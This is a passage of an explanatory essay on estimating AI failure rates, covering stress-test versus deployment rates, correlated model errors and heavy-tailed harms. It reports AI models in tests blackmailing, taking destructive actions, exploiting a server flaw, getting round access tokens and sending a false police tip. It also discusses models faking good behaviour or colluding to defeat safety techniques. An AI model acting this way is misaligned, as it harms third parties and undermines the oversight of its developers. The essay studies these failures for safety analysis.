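where w(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and P(x) is how often x occurs. A chatbot's answers vary, so w(x) becomes the elicitation probability, the chance that input x produces the bad behaviour when the model answers it once. Training determines w, but P depends on where people use the system and what they ask of it.

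An agent that fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests and 20% of hard ones has an overall failure rate of 0.03% if 1 request in 1,000 is hard. If 1 in 100 is hard, the rate is 0.21%, seven times as high.

Anthropic has reported failure rates for its Claude models ranging from below 0.0002% to 96%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the situations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers routine monitoring and stress tests. In one stress test of coding agents, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* gives results from replicas of the cybersecurity incidents. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* covers tests of whether a model would blackmail someone.

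| Behaviour | Model | Situation | Measured rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dishonesty | Claude Mythos Preview | Outputs that Anthropic monitored | Below 0.0002% | *Reckless Agentic Behavior* |
| Getting round a restriction | Claude Mythos Preview | Outputs that Anthropic monitored | Below 0.01% | *Reckless Agentic Behavior* |
| Destructive actions | Claude Mythos Preview | Coding stress test | 18–25% | *Reckless Agentic Behavior* |
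| Destructive actions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding stress test | 40–48% | *Reckless Agentic Behavior* |
| Severely harmful actions | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Replicas of real incidents | About 31–33% | Security Affairs |
| Blackmail | Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail tests | Up to 96% | Gulf News |
| Blackmail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Blackmail tests | None observed | Gulf News |

All of these are measurements. Even "below 0.01%" is a result that Anthropic observed, not a limit that it undertook to keep.

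A stress test is useful for comparing models. At failure rates around 20% and 40%, a few hundred runs are enough to show which model is worse, whereas at 0.01% they would probably show no failures. But a customer can't read the 18–25% as the chance that Mythos Preview will do something destructive on an ordinary coding job, because ordinary users don't write the start of its response to provoke it.

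To get from a stress test to a rate in use, someone has to estimate how often the situation arises:

P(failure) = P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)

In the cybersecurity incidents, for example, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Newer models did severe harm in about a third of the replicas, down from 82%. If such a misconfiguration affected 1 test run in 10,000, the newer models would do severe harm this way in about 3 runs in 100,000. Better configuration could lower that figure as effectively as better training. But the 1 in 10,000 is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of how often most of the situations that worry developers occur.

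### Counts and denominators

In California's records of driverless-car tests, Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox 58. But Waymo's cars had driven about 2.7 million miles, and Zoox's fewer than 100,000. Pan and colleagues give rates of 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.593 for Zoox, about seven times as high. Pony AI reported the fewest disengagements of the four companies, 43, but had the second-highest rate.

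The false police tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got round a fee or an access token to reach data. Neither Anthropic's summary nor Bot Mutiny's more detailed account gives the number of runs the cases came from. Without that number, nobody can tell whether Claude does such things once in a thousand runs or once in ten million, or whether newer models do them less often. The count of cases may also be too low, since Anthropic may not have found them all. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September.

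The cases still show what kinds of failure to look for, and Anthropic responded to them by switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Pan and colleagues recommend using accounts of incidents to classify causes, but decline to estimate rates from them. To estimate rates, they want records from real use that link each failure to the system's version and to its exposure, such as hours of work or the number of tool calls. They know of no public collection of such records for AI agents.

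A denominator can also mislead if it covers the wrong things. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, writes that Anthropic reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs after its first search for cybersecurity incidents. That is one incident per 47,000 runs, or one affected run in 23,500, because the three incidents involved six runs. The wider search found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 even though the number of known incidents rose.

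Most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they gave Claude little opportunity to break into anything. Counting only the 9.2 million that did show signs of it gives one incident in 2.3 million. The original 141,006 runs are the most relevant comparison for somebody planning another cybersecurity test, because Anthropic had selected them as tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. None of these figures is a rate for ordinary customers, because the tested models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

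### A European ceiling for automated driving

A rule can also state a tolerated rate before anyone measures the system. In August 2022, the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. A footnote gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for putting such vehicles on the market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use other measures if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

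As with Concorde, the benchmark is the existing accident record, and the number happens to match Concorde's limit for all catastrophic system failures combined. But the European limit counts deaths, so a crash that kills three people counts three times as much as a crash that kills one, whereas the Concorde limit counted each catastrophe once, however many people were on board.

A ceiling set per hour rather than per kilometre allows slower vehicles to cause more deaths over the same distance. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a robotaxi that averages 25 km/h in a city could cause 4 deaths per billion kilometres, while a lorry that averages 100 km/h on a motorway could cause 1. A manufacturer would also have to say which roads and weather the hours include.

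### Measuring more than how often an agent fails

Of two agents that fail equally often, one that always fails on the same few tasks can be much easier to work with than one that fails at random, because its users learn to avoid those tasks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measured reliability with twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions, and predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does.

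The researchers had each agent attempt 165 general assistant tasks from a test called GAIA and the 26 clean tasks from τ-bench five times each. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

One of their metrics for consistency is

(2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1 on that task, and so does one that fails every time. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores 0.36. The researchers deliberately separated consistency from accuracy in this way, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent is good at its job.

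Overall reliability improved only slightly across models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but some did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

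Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

The researchers calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, and subtracting the result from 1. They weight low-, medium- and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The most common violations in customer service were wrong charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare. The researchers keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but catastrophic harm. Their safety score has the same problem to a lesser degree, since an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of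 tasks and one that commits a severe violation in 1% both score 0.99.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, so it is not the probability of any event and can't be compared with a ceiling such as 1 failure in 1,000 tasks. The share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule can be compared with such a ceiling, but the experiment was too small to test one that low. It consisted of five attempts at each of 26 tasks, or 130 runs. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule in each run, independently of the others, would have an 88% chance of completing all 130 without breaking any.

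## Rare failures multiplied by billions of uses

If people used an agent two billion times a day and it broke a rule once in 1,000 runs, it would do so about two million times daily.

Two billion is a cautious figure for the largest AI service. In mid-2025, OpenAI confirmed that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, as TechRound reported. The service has grown since then. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion by late September, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian news report of OpenAI's figures. Counting each prompt as one use, two billion uses a day give these expected numbers of failures:

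| Failure rate per use | Failures per day | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 | 730,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2 | 730 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 | 1 |

The last rate is 1 ÷ (2 × 10⁹ × 365). If failures are independent, even that rate gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a year. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour allows far fewer failures than the same rate per prompt would, because aircraft fly far fewer hours than people send prompts. Rushby's example fleet flies about 10 million hours in its lifetime, so a catastrophic condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.01 times. The AI service receives 10 million prompts in about seven minutes. Even 5,000 such aircraft would fly only as many hours in their lifetimes as the service receives prompts in six hours. For a model in service for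 a year to match Rushby's figure of 0.01, its failure rate would have to be 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per prompt, about 70,000 times lower than aviation's limit.

The FAA's practice of estimating how many events to expect over the life of a fleet also applies to AI systems, although the risks differ. Every hour in the air puts a whole cabin at risk, whereas most prompts are requests that could hurt nobody however badly the model answered.

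### When the ceiling is on the total

A regulator could set a ceiling on the number of failures per year instead of the rate per use. If the ceiling is T failures and the service has N uses a year, the permitted rate per use is

p* = T ÷ N

so it has to fall as use grows. Use can also grow faster than the number of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If a service gained a third more users and everyone sent half as many messages again, its use would double. A ceiling of one failure a year would then require a rate of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ instead of 1.4 × 10⁻¹². A model that complied in spring could be in breach by autumn although nobody had changed it.

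The regulator also has to decide whether to limit failures for each company or for all companies together. If ten companies each have 200 million uses a day and each may have one failure a year, the total allowed is ten a year. A single company with all two billion uses would be allowed only one, so its model would have to be ten times as reliable. To limit the total, the regulator would have to divide one allowance among the companies, much as the British authorities divided Concorde's 10⁻⁷ among a hundred failure conditions, and divide it again whenever a new company entered the market.

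### Risk per use and risk to society

The argument for a ceiling on the failure rate per use is that each user's risk stays the same as the service grows. Someone who sends 20 prompts a day for 50 years sends 365,000 in all. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per prompt, their chance of ever encountering a failure is about 1 in 2,700, however many other people use the service. The benefits also grow along with the failures. If each use is worth 10 cents to the user and a failure does $1 million of damage, the expected damage is a tenth of a cent per use, and the benefits are 100 times the expected damage at any scale.

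This argument depends on the assumptions that the people who bear the risk also get the benefits, or at least compensation, that new uses resemble the old ones, and that 2,000 failures do only 2,000 times the harm of one. If people would otherwise have relied on a source that fails more often, such as a careless adviser, growth in use even reduces the total harm.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the main reason to care about the total number of failures. Developers may test a model on thousands of examples before release, but a deployed model might answer billions of queries a day, and a single failure could be catastrophic. For example, the model might give a workable recipe for a weapon to someone who will use it. The victims may not be users of the service, and the low failure rate per use does not reduce the harm to them. At a rate of 10⁻¹² per use, the chance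 of at least one such failure in a year is 0.07% for a service with two million uses a day and 52% for one with two billion.

People who want to limit the total number of failures must assume that a company's growth adds to overall use. If customers move from one company to another with an equally reliable model, the second company's total rises but society's does not. Those who want a limit must also explain why a larger total is objectionable when the benefits have grown too. They could answer that no amount of convenience could justify more than a certain chance of catastrophe, or that benefits grow more slowly than risks because people take up the most valuable uses first.

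Those answers are convincing for an engineered pandemic but rather weak for a wrong refund. A cap on the failure rate per use therefore suits limited, correctable harms to the user. A cap on total failures suits harms that spread to other people and do serious damage even if they happen only once. A developer can adopt both. Whether exposing many people to a tiny risk wrongs any of them is a separate moral question.

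### When every copy has the same flaw

The expected numbers of failures above hold whether or not failures are independent, but the chances of at least one failure hold only if failures are independent. Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers set during training), so they share the same flaws. A change in tax law could make a standard answer wrong for everyone overnight, or thousands of agents could read the same misleading web page on the same morning.

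Two services can each have two billion uses a day and an average failure rate of 10⁻⁹, or two failures a day, but differ in when those failures happen. In the steady service, failures are independent of one another. The bursty service has 2,000 failures on one day out of 1,000 and none on the other days.

| | Steady service | Bursty service |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 2 | 2 |
| Days without a failure | 14% | 99.9% |
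| Years without a failure | Practically none | 69% |
| Days with more than ten failures | About 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose each failure deletes a customer's folder, and a support team can restore up to 20 folders a day before the backups expire. At the steady service, the team restores practically all of them. At the bursty service, it restores 20 out of 2,000, and 1,980 customers permanently lose their files. The two services have the same average failure rate, but the bursty one causes far more permanent harm.

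The comparison reverses if a single failure would be catastrophic, and it is then better for failures with the same average rate to come in bursts. The steady service has an 86% chance of at least one failure on any given day, while the bursty service has a 31% chance of one in a whole year.

A simple common-cause model covers both services. On any day there is a probability q that a shared trigger is present. If it is, each use fails with probability p₁, and if not, with probability p₀. Within a day, the uses are independent. The average failure rate is then

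p = (1 − q) × p₀ + q × p₁

For the steady service, p₀ and p₁ are both 10⁻⁹, so the trigger makes no difference. For the bursty service, q is 0.001, p₀ is zero and p₁ is 10⁻⁶, so it averages 2,000 failures on a day with the trigger.

The shared trigger makes failures on the same day correlated. Correlation here runs from 0, when one use's failure tells us nothing about another's, to 1, when they always fail together. If ρ is the correlation between any two uses on the same day, the variance of the daily number of failures, a measure of how widely it swings, is

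n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

At the bursty service, ρ is only about one in a million. No ordinary test would detect such a weak correlation. But n is two billion, so the variance is about 4,000 instead of 2, and the standard deviation rises from 1.4 failures a day to 63.

In practice, nobody knows q or p₁ in advance. A developer who has run the bursty service for 500 days has a 61% chance of having seen no failures, and in that case might reasonably conclude that it is the safer of the two.

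### How far language models' errors coincide

Asking the same model again is close to no check at all. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models judge whether evidence supported a claim, whether mathematical solutions and programs were correct, and whether answers were true. They used a continuous version of the common-cause model, in which each model has a hidden score

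Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

where W is a random component that all the models share and ε is a random component of each model's own. The model approves an item if its score falls below a cut-off. When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers, the median correlation between the hidden scores was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Taking the majority of three such samples reduced the cost of errors by almost nothing.

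Using different models helps more, but they are far from independent. Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from different families. At that level, if each model is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote among infinitely many would still be wrong about 14% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on rough numerical estimates, with error correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models.

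Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give a third. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a test question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

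A weaker model may make a more independent checker. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. But mixing the two groups did not always make the majority vote more accurate, because the added judges can be less accurate themselves.

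The highest correlation between different companies' models is less informative than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. But Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had different reasons for their forecasts.

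Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The result is a reason not to estimate the risk of total failure from pairs alone, but it has two limitations. With only 17 cases, the true share could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model appear to fail.

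Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation ρ, it is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Kohli's nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more such models could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

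Almost all of these studies measured wrong answers to test questions, where errors are common, rather than rare harmful actions. They also gave every model the same questions, but two customers seldom send the same prompt. A correlation of 0.6 between two models on one question is therefore not the ρ in the formula for daily failures. The studies are more relevant to a developer who wants one model to check another.

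For that case, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are now the two models' error rates. If one model fails 10% of the time and the other 5%, both fail together 0.5% of the time if they are independent, and up to 5% if the better model fails only when the other does. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by reading their internal activity to see whether they accepted false claims. With one of the two reading methods, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other method it rose slightly. Each model's own accuracy mattered more than its family.

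The correlation matters much more when failures are rare. Suppose a model and its checker each fail on 1 task in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 task in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.26, both fail on about 1 in 38,000, so adding the checker cuts the failure rate by a factor of about four instead of 10,000. Nobody has established that correlations measured on common errors persist at such low rates, but a developer who multiplies the two rates together is assuming that the correlation is practically zero.

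### Safety techniques that fail together

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai apply the same reasoning to the methods developers use to make models safe. In their example, a catastrophe happens only if ten techniques all fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of catastrophe is one in ten billion if the techniques fail independently, but 10% if they all fail under the same conditions.

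Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as models that learn early to fake good behaviour, or AI systems that collude. Three of the techniques are easy to add to present training methods: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. They judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions. For instance, each depends on good answers being easier to recognise than to produce.

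They see more promise in combining debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Debate might expose a model that fakes good behaviour, and representation engineering does not rely on a judge who can tell good answers from bad. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. In their analysis, the only one of the seven techniques without this weakness is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act. They doubt companies would accept the likely loss of performance.

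A less reliable technique can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the existing protection fails 10% of the time. A new technique that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, reduces the combined failure rate to 5%. A technique that fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one, reduces it to 2%.

The general argument is sound, but Dung and Mai acknowledge that the comparison behind it is tentative. They assign no probabilities, and two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition can still fail on different occasions. Some entries in their table are also doubtful. One is iterated amplification, in which a human splits hard tasks among weaker AIs to train a stronger one. Dung and Mai list it as resistant to both deception and collusion, but write in their text that it may be prone to both.

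The 10% in their example is also closer to the probability that the techniques do not work than to a failure rate per use. If advanced models learn to fake good behaviour, and no technique in use can prevent it, that would be true of every copy on every day, so averaging over two billion uses would not make the outcome more predictable.

### Finding failures sooner and fixing every copy

Scale also helps developers find failures. If one use in a million fails, a service with two billion uses a day has a failure every 43 seconds on average, while a service with 10,000 uses a day has one every 100 days.

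A large service discovers a fault sooner than a small one, but not necessarily after fewer victims. Suppose that users report one failure in 100, and that the developer investigates after ten reports. About 1,000 failures then happen before the investigation starts, whatever the size of the service. The large service reaches that number in half a day, while the small one would take over 270 years. If the repair takes three days, the large service has another 6,000 failures, making 7,000 in total. Without the repair, it would have had 730,000 in a year. Most of these 7,000 failures happen during the repair, so a large service could prevent many of them by switching off the feature within minutes.

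One repair can remove all these failures only if they share a cause. If 1,000 failures come from 1,000 unrelated flaws, correcting one flaw leaves 999 failures. When a burst of failures comes from a flaw in the weights that all copies of a model share, a single update can end it.

Somebody must also notice the failures. People soon notice a deleted folder, but they may never find out that a model gave them slightly wrong medical advice. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that Claude had sent a false tip to the police. Even quick discovery helps little if the first failure is catastrophic.

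The developer must also be able to reach every copy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all customers within hours, but a developer cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. The repair also has to work. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's emergency directive covered every aircraft of the type but did not prevent the second crash.

An update can also introduce a new flaw into every copy at once. Developers can limit this risk by giving the update to a small share of users first. If 1% of uses go to the new version and it fails once in a million uses, it causes about 20 failures on the first day instead of 2,000. The other 99% of uses keep the old flaw for longer, so the developer has to weigh a known problem against a possible new one. A small first release reveals only fairly common flaws. At one failure per billion uses, the new version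 would cause an average of 0.02 failures a day, and a trial of a few days would almost certainly miss the flaw.

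## When a few failures do most of the harm

Halving a service's failure rate does not necessarily halve the harm, because some failures do more harm than others. Suppose two agents make payments for a company. Agent A makes a mistake in 1 task in 10,000, and every mistake costs $100. Agent B makes a mistake in 1 task in 100,000. Of its mistakes, 999 in 1,000 also cost $100, but the remaining one costs $10 million.

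| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm per task | 1 cent | About 10 cents |
| Chance of a loss above $1 million in 10 million tasks | None | 9.5% |

Both agents meet a ceiling of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks. Agent B fails a tenth as often, does ten times as much expected harm, and is the only one that could bankrupt the company. If p is the failure rate and X is the harm from one failure, then

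expected harm per use = p × E[X]

chance per use of harm above x = p × P(X > x)

where E[X] is the average harm per failure. A ceiling on p puts no limit on the expected harm, because E[X] can be any size. It does limit the chance of a large loss, but only to p itself, so a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would allow a $10 million loss in 1 task in 10,000.

A ceiling on expected harm is more useful than a ceiling on the failure rate. If the expected harm is at most 1 cent per task, losses of $10 million can happen at most once in a billion tasks. At two billion tasks a day, that still allows two such losses daily. Applying the ceiling also requires knowing the expected harm, which testing may not reveal. A developer who watched Agent B for a million tasks would see about ten failures, and there is a 99% chance that each would cost only $100.

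### A heavy tail in numbers

Real harms come in more than two sizes. They have a heavy tail if a few very large ones make up much of the total. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define by

P(X > x) = (L ÷ x)^α, for x of at least L

Here L is the smallest possible harm and α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. With L at $1,000 and α at 1.1, losses of at least $10,000 are about 12.6 times as rare as losses of at least $1,000, and the same ratio holds between $10 million and $1 million. Half of all failures cost less than $1,900, but the average cost is α × L ÷ (α − 1), or $11,000.

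The worst fraction q of failures causes a share of the total harm equal to

q^(1 − 1/α)

For the worst 1%, this is 0.01^(1/11), or about 66%. For the worst 10% it is about 81%.

Suppose a developer eliminates the mildest 90% of failures, those that cost less than about $8,100. The failure rate drops tenfold, say from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but 81% of the harm remains. Eliminating the worst 1% instead would remove two-thirds of the harm but hardly change the rate. A developer who must meet a ceiling on the rate will eliminate the mild failures, which are also the easiest to find because there are so many of them.

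The result depends heavily on the exponent:

| Tail exponent | Harm caused by the worst 1% of failures | Harm left after removing the mildest 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |

If all failures did equal harm, the two columns would show 1% and 10%, and the harm would be proportional to the failure rate.

### Why observed averages are usually too low

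With an exponent of 1.1, about 93% of failures cost less than the true average of $11,000. Averaging many failures helps little. Half of all records of 1,000 failures have an observed average below about $6,000, and half of all records of a million failures have one below about $8,400. This is because losses too rare to appear in most records contribute much of the true average. When one does appear, the observed average jumps far above the true average. In large records the observed average is too low about 91% of the time, and more data makes the error smaller but doesn't make underestimates less frequent.

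In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2018) calculates that a reliable average takes more than a billion times as many observations when the data follow a Pareto distribution in which 20% of cases make up 80% of the total as when they follow a bell curve. His *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the figures as 30 observations for the bell curve and 10¹¹ for the 80/20 distribution. A service with two billion uses a day and one failure per million uses would need about 137,000 years to record 10¹¹ failures.

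The average is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less. If we sort the failures into bands, each covering losses up to ten times as large as the band before, then with an exponent of 1.1 each band adds about 79% as much to the average as the previous one, and the sum settles at a finite value. With an exponent of 1, every band adds the same amount, and with 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the last, so in both cases the sum grows without end. In practice, when the mean is infinite, the observed average keeps climbing as the record gets longer.

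One way round this is to estimate the exponent first and calculate the average from it, which Taleb recommends over averaging the losses directly. But the calculated average is very sensitive to the exponent when the exponent is near 1. If the true exponent is 1.1, an estimate from 100 large losses has a standard error of about 0.11. An estimate one standard error too high gives an average of $5,800 instead of $11,000, and an estimate one standard error too low gives an infinite average. The method also assumes that losses larger than any in the record follow the same pattern as those in it.

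### If harm has an upper limit

One objection is that no real harm is infinite. A company cannot lose more money than exists, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) points out that no pandemic can kill more people than are alive. If harm has an upper limit, its average must be finite.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, accept this, but show that the average then depends on the limit, which the data may say nothing about. Their method is to transform each loss Y into

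L − H × log((H − Y) ÷ (H − L))

where H is the largest possible loss. This hardly alters losses far below H but stretches those near it towards infinity, so that the ordinary methods for unlimited tails apply. They estimate the exponent of the transformed data and then convert back to get what they call the shadow mean, the average that the observed losses do not reveal. To use the method, however, one has to supply H.

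The average loss depends heavily on the largest loss assumed possible. With an exponent of 0.7, a smallest loss of $1,000 and a sharp cut-off at the largest, the average is about $145,000 if the largest possible loss is $1 billion and about $1.2 million if it is $1 trillion. To tell the two cases apart from the record alone, an analyst would need to see a loss above $1 billion. If the cut-off is $1 trillion, only about 1 failure in 16,000 is that large, so a record of 1,000 failures has a 94% chance of containing none.

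Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better, and warn that an artificial limit can give misleading results. The objection that real losses have a limit is therefore correct but seldom helps. It helps most when the limit is known because somebody set it, as with an agent that can spend only the money in one account.

### What severity records show

Records of AI incidents do not yet show how heavy the tail is. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from an MIT database that rates the severity of each kind of harm from 1 to 5. A 5 is worse than a 4, but it could be twice as bad or ten thousand times as bad, so no one can calculate a tail exponent from these ratings.

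Insurers have looked at trends instead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that incidents involving leading AI systems roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The worst cases seem to have become more serious over a similar period, from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If both trends are real, the failure rate has fallen while the losses that matter most to insurers have become more severe.

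Trout and colleagues warn that their data are too noisy and cover too short a time to support strong conclusions. A longer list of incidents also tends to include a larger maximum, so the rise in the worst cases is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest of n losses typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). If incidents quadruple in two years and the exponent α stays at 1.1, the largest loss will typically be about 3.5 times as large even though the tail has not changed. The better reason to expect larger losses is that companies are giving AI systems more access and more consequential work.

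Cyber losses are better documented, but still poorly. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, started with 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, but only 3,792 had both a recorded loss and the company details they needed. Among malicious data breaches, the median loss was $530,000 and the mean was $24.9 million. They concluded that cyber losses generally follow distributions with an infinite mean. But companies avoid reporting such events, and the few with a published loss may not be typical.

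In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents with several victims. Incidents ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare, which corresponds to a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 0.74. But they measured size by a weighted count of victims, which they assumed roughly tracks the money lost. Two distributions whose tails eventually fall off faster fitted slightly better, but not by enough to rule out the Pareto.

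Those alternatives imply very different risks of catastrophe. Henderson and colleagues used the Pareto distribution to estimate that an incident 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would happen about once every 206 years. They consider this reassuring, since natural disasters have caused comparable losses more often. But when they repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 621 years, about three times the original estimate.

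Chen and Wang list exponents from other fields, including 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. In a study of banks' losses from errors, fraud and similar causes, six of eight business lines had exponents below 1, but only two were significantly below it. These results make a heavy tail for AI harms plausible, but they do not measure it. Perrier (2025) adds a theoretical case in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, deriving conditions under which an AI system that jumps suddenly past a critical threshold would produce heavy-tailed harm. Whether real systems meet those conditions is an empirical question.

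Taleb argues that no number of years without an enormous loss can prove that the distribution of losses has a light tail, although a single such loss can prove that the tail is heavy. A developer whose model has so far caused only small losses therefore cannot use that record to measure the risk of large ones.

### Ceilings that take size into account

Setting a separate maximum failure rate for each severity class, as aviation does, stops a developer from offsetting a rise in severe failures with a fall in mild ones. To apply these limits, someone must predict how bad each kind of failure would be, which Boeing failed to do for MCAS, and then show that the worst kinds are rare enough.

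The top class also needs an upper limit on cost. In the Pareto example, suppose the top class contains all failures that cost more than $1 million. Only about 1 failure in 2,000 is this large, but these failures cause half of all the harm and cost $11 million on average. If the exponent were 1 or less, their average cost would be infinite, however low the tolerated rate. Aviation largely avoids this problem because an airliner carries a limited number of people. Taleb asks readers to imagine a crash that killed everyone who had ever flown, and argues that the priority would then be to limit the damage rather than to make crashes rarer.

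A frequency-consequence curve replaces the classes with a sliding scale, on which the permitted frequency falls continuously as the harm grows. A simple version is

permitted frequency of harm above x = c ÷ x^b

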